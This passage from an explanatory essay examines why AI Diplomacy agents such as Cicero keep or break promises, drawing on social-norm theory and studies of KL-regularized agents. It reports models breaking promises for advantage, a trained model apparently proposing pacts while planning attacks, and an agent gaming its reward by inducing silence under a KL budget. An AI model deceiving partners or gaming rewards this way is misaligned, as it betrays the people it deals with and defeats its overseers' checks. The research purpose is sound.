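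Conversation seemed to affect how OpenAI's o3 played. In games without messages, it beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points on the researchers' scale, where both scored about 41 in the full game. With messages, its lead shrank to an insignificant 0.65 points. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 became reluctant to take territory from players it was on good terms with.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) studies promises in a setting where invalid orders are less of a problem. Language models publicly announce what they will do in a one-round game with fully specified payoffs, then choose their actions. The study concludes that leading models easily break public promises out of self-interest. Because the game ends after one round, other players can't retaliate against a model that breaks its word. They can in Diplomacy, so models might be more careful about breaking promises there.

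### How closely language models negotiate like people

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compared the messages that models and people write. The researchers used a language model to label eight tactics, including discussing moves, giving reasons, building rapport, apologising and reassuring the other player. In 4,000 human games, all eight tactics correlated with gaining supply centres in the same year. The correlations were modest, at 0.24 for discussing moves and 0.20 for building rapport, and they do not prove that the messages caused the gains. When the researchers controlled for how much each player wrote, reassurance was associated with smaller gains.

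They then gave three language models 1,000 negotiations from human games and had each write the next reply. They compared how often each tactic appeared per sentence in each model's replies and in the human ones. Magistral, with 24 billion parameters, came closest to people. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate another model's reasoning was furthest away. All three models matched people's use of reassurance and personal thoughts poorly.

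Li and colleagues next trained the models on 18,420 human messages from turns in which the player's position improved. This moved all three closer to the human profile, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies, but they still differed from people in reassurance and personal thoughts. The models did not play full games, so the experiment could not test whether they kept their promises or won more often. A model could learn to apologise as often as people do and still break its promises, as Cicero's excuse about unread messages illustrates.

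Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when reward training has no penalty for departing from the original model. They trained Qwen3-235B on the full game, mainly by rewarding it for gaining supply centres, with a small bonus for each message. During training, the model changed how often it did several things, including speaking as Napoleon, dividing the map into "your area" and "my area", and switching languages mid-conversation. The language switching resembles the drift of the 2017 negotiators, though Qwen3 started with a far better command of English.

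An automated summary of the games also suggested that the model was proposing pacts while secretly planning to attack the same players. To test this, the researchers asked other language models which of two passages came from later in training, with and without the suggestion as a clue. The clue did not help significantly (p = 0.653). The model may still have become more deceptive, because each passage was only 250 tokens long, which is probably too short to contain both an offer of peace and the plan to break it.

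## Norm-compliance, imitation or prediction

Cicero broke a commitment in fewer than 1% of its messages to people, but that rate does not explain why it usually kept its word. It might have followed a human norm of keeping promises, copied people who usually keep theirs, or predicted that keeping its promises would benefit it. These explanations imply the same move in most positions, but different moves when a player can gain by breaking a promise.

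### What following a norm requires

In *The Rules We Live By*, a chapter from 2006, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that enough members of a group know and prefer to follow, provided that they hold two beliefs about the others. The first is that enough people follow the rule, which Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation. The second is that enough people expect them to follow it, which she calls a normative expectation. Some people comply because they accept this second expectation as legitimate. Others comply only if they think they might be punished for breaking the rule.

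Because the preference is conditional, one can test for it by asking what a person would do if the expectations changed. Someone who tells the truth almost automatically might stop after learning that everybody else lies, since honesty would then put them at a disadvantage. Most people, though, would go on brushing their teeth whatever others did. Both habits are regular, so one could not tell which is a norm from a record of how often people do each.

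Norms matter most where following them means giving something up. In one of Bicchieri's examples, two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other player nothing. A player who cares only about money will defect whatever the other does, but a player who follows a norm of cooperation, and expects the other to do the same, would rather earn 3 by cooperating than 4 by defecting. If both players have this preference, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium.

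Following a convention does not require an agent to sacrifice its own interest, so an agent that predicts people accurately and serves its own interest will follow their conventions. If everyone reads a convoy order to Switzerland as a draw proposal, for example, the agent will use that order when it wants a draw. But it will follow a norm only when breaking the norm would not benefit it.

### One promise and three agents

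Suppose people in some position break a certain promise 5% of the time, and breaking it raises a player's expected score by five percentage points.

An imitator breaks the promise 5% of the time, however large the gain. A norm-follower keeps it unless the norm itself excuses the breach, perhaps because the other player has already broken their word. An agent that chooses moves by Cicero's rule, with $\lambda = 0.003$, compares the gain with the extra penalty for the less common choice:

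$$0.003 \times \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 0.009$$

The gain is more than five times the penalty, so this agent breaks the promise every time. The table varies the gain and the human habit.

| Gain from the breach | People break the promise | Imitator | Norm-follower | Extra penalty | Agent with Cicero's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% of the time | Breaks it 5% of the time | Breaks it only if excused | 0.009 | Always breaks it |
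| 0.005 | 5% of the time | Breaks it 5% of the time | Breaks it only if excused | 0.009 | Never breaks it |
| 0.05 | 0.1% of the time | Breaks it 0.1% of the time | Breaks it only if excused | 0.021 | Always breaks it |

The penalty stops an agent from breaking a promise only when it outweighs the gain from doing so. If the agent would gain 0.05, the penalty would stop it only if people broke the promise less often than about once in 17 million times.

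Cicero's actual anchor policy also takes the conversation as input, so an explicit promise can make a breach far less likely under that policy, which increases the penalty for choosing it. The promise can even remove the breach from the short list of moves that Cicero considers.

Breaches are also penalized less because the penalty applies to a complete set of orders, and a player can usually keep a promise in many ways, by combining the promised order with different orders for other units. Suppose people keep the promise 95% of the time, divided evenly among 19 such combinations, while the breach is a single combination. Each combination then has a probability of 5%, so the breach incurs no extra penalty.

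An agent that breaks promises exactly as often as people do might still not be following their norm. Suppose people break five promises in a hundred, always to players who lied to them first. An agent following the norm would break the same five, while an imitator that could not see the earlier lies would also break about five, but mostly to players who had done nothing wrong. Cicero's models took only recent messages and orders as input, so they could miss an old betrayal.

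### Human reciprocity in the anchor

Cicero's developers, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, wrote in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that self-play without human data had produced a policy "inconsistent with the norms and expectations of potential human allies". To correct this, they used an anchor trained on people who reward help and retaliate against attacks.

This gives the penalty some of the conditional character that Bicchieri describes, because Cicero's restraint depends partly on how the other player has behaved. If Germany has just attacked France, people playing France often break a promise to Germany, so the anchor puts only a small penalty on doing so. If Germany has kept its word, people break the promise less often and the penalty is higher.

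The value network is another influence, because its designers trained it to estimate a position's value assuming that play continues in a human-like way. If an attack usually provokes revenge, the positions it leads to should get lower values. The 0.05 in the example would then be the gain after subtracting the expected harm from revenge. Under Bicchieri's definition, players who keep promises only out of fear of punishment can still count as norm-followers if they also believe that others expect them to comply.

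A defender of this view can also appeal to the role of shared practice in norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* explains that philosophers represent norms as equilibria supported by self-fulfilling expectations. Bicchieri calls her definition a "rational reconstruction" and does not claim that people consciously go through its conditions. People often comply without thinking, so it would be unfair to demand more deliberation from Cicero than from the people it played.

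Cicero's habit of going silent before an attack has a human parallel. Bicchieri cites Colin Turnbull's 1972 account of the Ik, a starving people in Uganda who repaired their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and expect a favour in return. They avoided situations where the norm of reciprocity would apply. A player who stops writing to a neighbour likewise avoids making a promise they would have to break.

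Cicero has no clear counterpart to a normative expectation. Its penalty measures only how unusual a move is, and its value network does not take messages as input. People may punish an attack more severely if it breaks a promise, but Cicero's estimate of the gain from attacking would not reflect this. The anchor may have captured some of people's reluctance to break promises, but at $\lambda = 0.003$ a modest gain outweighs it.

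### Copying people, or copying how they improve

The anchor is an imitation policy that learned from both betrayals and loyalty. It has no label for either, and it reproduces each as often as people do in similar positions. Cicero's language model likewise learned both sincere promises and false excuses from people.

Cicero's moves are harder to explain as copies, since its planner often departs from what people would most likely do. Perhaps the planner copies something more general than individual moves. When Jacob and colleagues added search to the chess program Maia, its predictions improved most for players rated above those it had learned from. They suggest that as people get better, their play changes in much the way that search with a strong penalty changes an imitation policy. Such an agent would play like a somewhat better human than those it learned from.

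This argument depends on the penalty being strong. With the weakest penalty in the chess and Go tests, the search predicted strong players' moves slightly less accurately than the imitation policy alone. Games have different reward scales, so these results do not show how weak the penalty can be in Diplomacy before predictions get worse. But if people keep a promise 95% of the time in some position and an agent always breaks it, the agent is not copying them there, and it is not obvious that a better player would break it either.

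Copying human play also gives little guidance in new situations. If the recorded games contain nothing like the current position, the anchor still assigns a probability to every move, but those probabilities are guesses. People in a new situation can ask what an existing norm requires or what others would regard as fair.

### Predicting people and replying to them

The designers' account of their method fits prediction best. In the paper on Diplodocus, Bakhtin and colleagues write that piKL is meant to model human behaviour, but that the best policy in a cooperative setting should be closer to a best response to that behaviour, meaning the policy that scores highest against what the others are expected to do. Diplodocus and Cicero apply this idea by choosing their own moves with a lower λ than most of those they use to predict other players. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that this gives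 Cicero more leeway to depart from the most likely human move when that move is a poor one. The conversation therefore influences Cicero's predictions of other players more than its own moves.

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) separates the two steps completely. It first builds models of human players with different levels of skill, then trains another agent to respond well to them. The game is Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score, so nobody gains by misleading a partner. A good response to people's conventions in Hanabi is usually to follow them, but in Diplomacy the same kind of agent has a reason to break its word.

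Prediction in this sense can differ from human frequencies. In the promise example, Cicero's planner would predict that another player in that position breaks the promise about 54% of the time, although people do so only 5% of the time. This is because the planner averages over six λ values from 0.001 to 0.3, and imagined players with the lowest values almost always take the gain. Cicero's designers raised these values in positions where the result was very uncertain, because people seemed to pay less attention to small advantages there. Higher values would bring the prediction closer to 5%. The planner still predicts more opportunism than the anchor does, which protects Cicero from trusting other players too much.

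Cicero's designers required its messages to match its current plan, whether or not other players were honest, so this important part of its conduct does not come from prediction. Bicchieri distinguishes moral rules from social norms partly on the ground that people may follow a moral rule whatever they expect of others. Cicero's rule resembles a moral rule in that respect, though Cicero did not adopt it for itself.

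### Acts that no person would commit

KL penalties have a more general problem because an imitation policy has to guess what a person would do in new situations. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that penalizing an agent for departing from such a policy may not prevent it from doing things the imitated person would never do.

KL divergence has no equivalent of the rule that two towns each a mile from a third are at most two miles apart. Suppose a person never performs some act, and an imitator gives that act a 1% chance but otherwise matches the person. The divergence of the person from the imitator is $\ln(1/0.99)$, or about 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because the agent sometimes performs the act and the person never does.

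Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that considers every computable explanation of a person's behaviour and gives more weight to simpler ones. For each explanation, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, and then predicts that the person will do whatever maximises the agent's reward. Data from before the event therefore cannot distinguish the two.

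If the twin's program is 20 bits longer than the original, the twin starts with about a millionth of the original's weight ($2^{-20}$). An agent can wait for the event and then act as the twin predicts. Its total KL divergence is at most about 14 nats, however long it continues. At Cicero's λ, the penalty would be about 0.04, less than the gain from the broken promise.

More training data hardly helps. Cohen and colleagues prove that as the data grows, the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened increases extremely slowly. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

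They also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral, in which an agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation and the unmodified model wrote the student's. The agent received a higher reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. The researchers capped the agent's total divergence from its anchor, which was also the unmodified Mixtral, at either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

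With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier rated each silence as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its allowance early to establish the silence. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used very little of the allowance. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less reliably. It even left some remarks unanswered, such as "I didn't want to bother you".

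Ten nats corresponds to a rarity of one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher behaves like this in even that many real conversations. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the unmodified model over the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can turn an imitator towards a simple, unusual pattern with little penalty, but the theorem also relies on the best way to earn reward being generally simple, which the experiment does not show. The theorem also assumes ideal prediction, which no real program can carry out. Cicero is even further from that setting, because it plans one turn at a time and chooses from a short list of moves that are likely under its anchor.

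Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one, which Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda had developed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). The pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible explanations of the person's behaviour and gives each act the lowest probability it has under any of them. If an act has a probability of 5%, 1% and zero under three explanations, the imitator uses zero. The probabilities of the acts may then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help.

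If the true explanation is in the set, a penalty based on this imitator restrains the agent at least as much as one based on the person's real policy. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of the method, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. It would also not prevent broken promises in Diplomacy, because it rules out only what people never do, and Diplomacy players do betray each other.

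### Agents built to punish broken agreements

Designers can also write retaliation directly into an agent's goals. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind did this in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), using Diplomacy agents that exchanged formal contracts instead of ordinary language. They started with no-press agents that had learned from human games and then improved through reinforcement learning, with no penalty for departing from human play.

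In some games, the agents could agree only on peace for the next turn, which meant staying out of each other's provinces and supply centres. In others, two agents could agree on every order both would give. The agents simulated the likely results of contracts to look for deals that benefited both sides. While contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate peace won up to 56% more often than silent ones, and agents that could agree on exact orders won up to 2.49 times as often as silent ones.

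Kramár and colleagues then introduced agents that could break contracts. The more sophisticated kind assumed its partner would comply and chose the most profitable reply, even if that broke the contract. These agents won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements.

The researchers tried two defences. One type of agent stopped negotiating with anyone who had broken a contract with it. The other, called a sanctioning agent, changed its goal for the rest of the game and maximised

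$$V_i - \alpha V_j, \qquad \alpha = 1$$

where $V_i$ is its own chance of winning and $V_j$ is the contract-breaker's. Suppose one move raises its own chance by 2 percentage points, and another lowers its own by 1 but the contract-breaker's by 5. The first move scores 2 and the second scores 4, so it accepts a loss in order to punish. When sanctioning agents outnumbered the contract-breakers, the contract-breakers won much less often than they did.

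Kramár and colleagues next tuned a contract-breaker against six sanctioning agents. It kept every contract until the immediate gain from a breach was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. In the games where it broke a contract under the peace protocol, it did so on turn 82 on average, and the games lasted 101 turns on average. It won 53.1% of those games, partly because it had waited for a favourable position.

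Cheating still helped, but only slightly. The tuned agent won 1.7% more often than a sanctioning agent under the peace protocol and 1.0% more often under the other. If every game has a winner, the tuned agent won about 14.5% of the peace games, compared with 14.3% for a sanctioning agent. The tuned agent kept 99.8% of its contracts under the peace protocol and 99.7% under the other.

A low rate of broken promises is weak evidence of norm-compliance, because the tuned agent kept almost all its agreements while following a rule for when to cheat. Kramár and colleagues point out that people playing Diplomacy sometimes use the same strategy, keeping their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game.

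The sanctions were also not fully stable. Punishing others puts the punisher at a disadvantage, especially when many agents break contracts, so a sanctioning agent that kept learning might stop punishing or start cheating. People can uphold a norm because they believe they ought to keep a promise, even when punishment is unlikely, but the DeepMind agents had only punishment to enforce it. They also played only against other programs, so the experiment does not show whether people would accept their sanctions as fair.

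### Tests that would tell the explanations apart

A good test would change one reason for keeping a promise and leave the others unchanged. Cicero's developers came close to this when they replaced England's friendly reply with a hostile one, and Cicero attacked instead of withdrawing. But the hostile reply also made withdrawal more dangerous, so a norm-follower who no longer trusted England and a player interested only in its score might both have attacked.

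A clearer test would check whether Cicero betrays allies more often when they cannot punish it. Researchers could compare pairs of similar positions in which Cicero has promised to support an ally and would gain equally in the short term by attacking it. In one position the ally could retaliate, and in the other it would have no units left nearby. A norm-follower would keep its promise in both. A predictor would break it more often when the ally was helpless, and an imitator's rate of betrayal would change only as much as people's does. Kramár and colleagues' tuned agent is an example of this kind of opportunism, but the published studies of Cicero do not include the comparison.

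A known last turn also removes the threat of retaliation. Games in the 2022 league had a fixed end date, so researchers could compare how often Cicero broke promises in the last turn with how often it did so in earlier years, and make the same comparison for the people in those games. A sharp rise for Cicero alone would point to prediction, provided its value network accounts for the approaching end. If people's rate also rose, the result would be harder to interpret, since the norm among Diplomacy players might excuse a last-turn betrayal. The league's published results do not break down promises by year.

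Bicchieri defines a norm relative to a population, so the same rule can be a norm in one group and not in another. All of Cicero's human games came from one website. Researchers could train a second anchor on games from a community with stricter customs about promises, then use it in only one part of Cicero at a time. If it changed Cicero's conduct mainly when used to predict the other players, that would be evidence for prediction. If it had a large effect when used only in the penalty on Cicero's own moves, imitation or norm-compliance would be more plausible. The driving researchers who adapted an anchor from one city to another worked on a related problem, but nobody appears to have tried this with Cicero.

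Lasting identities would add the effect of reputation, which the league's anonymity mostly removed. Cicero as built would probably keep its promises at the same rate under a permanent name, because its planner considers only the current game, so that result would not be evidence about norms. The test requires an agent that remembers earlier games and earns rewards across many of them. If such an agent kept its promises under a permanent name but broke them when anonymous, it would be protecting its reputation. Kramár and colleagues suggest repeated games and reputation systems as future work.
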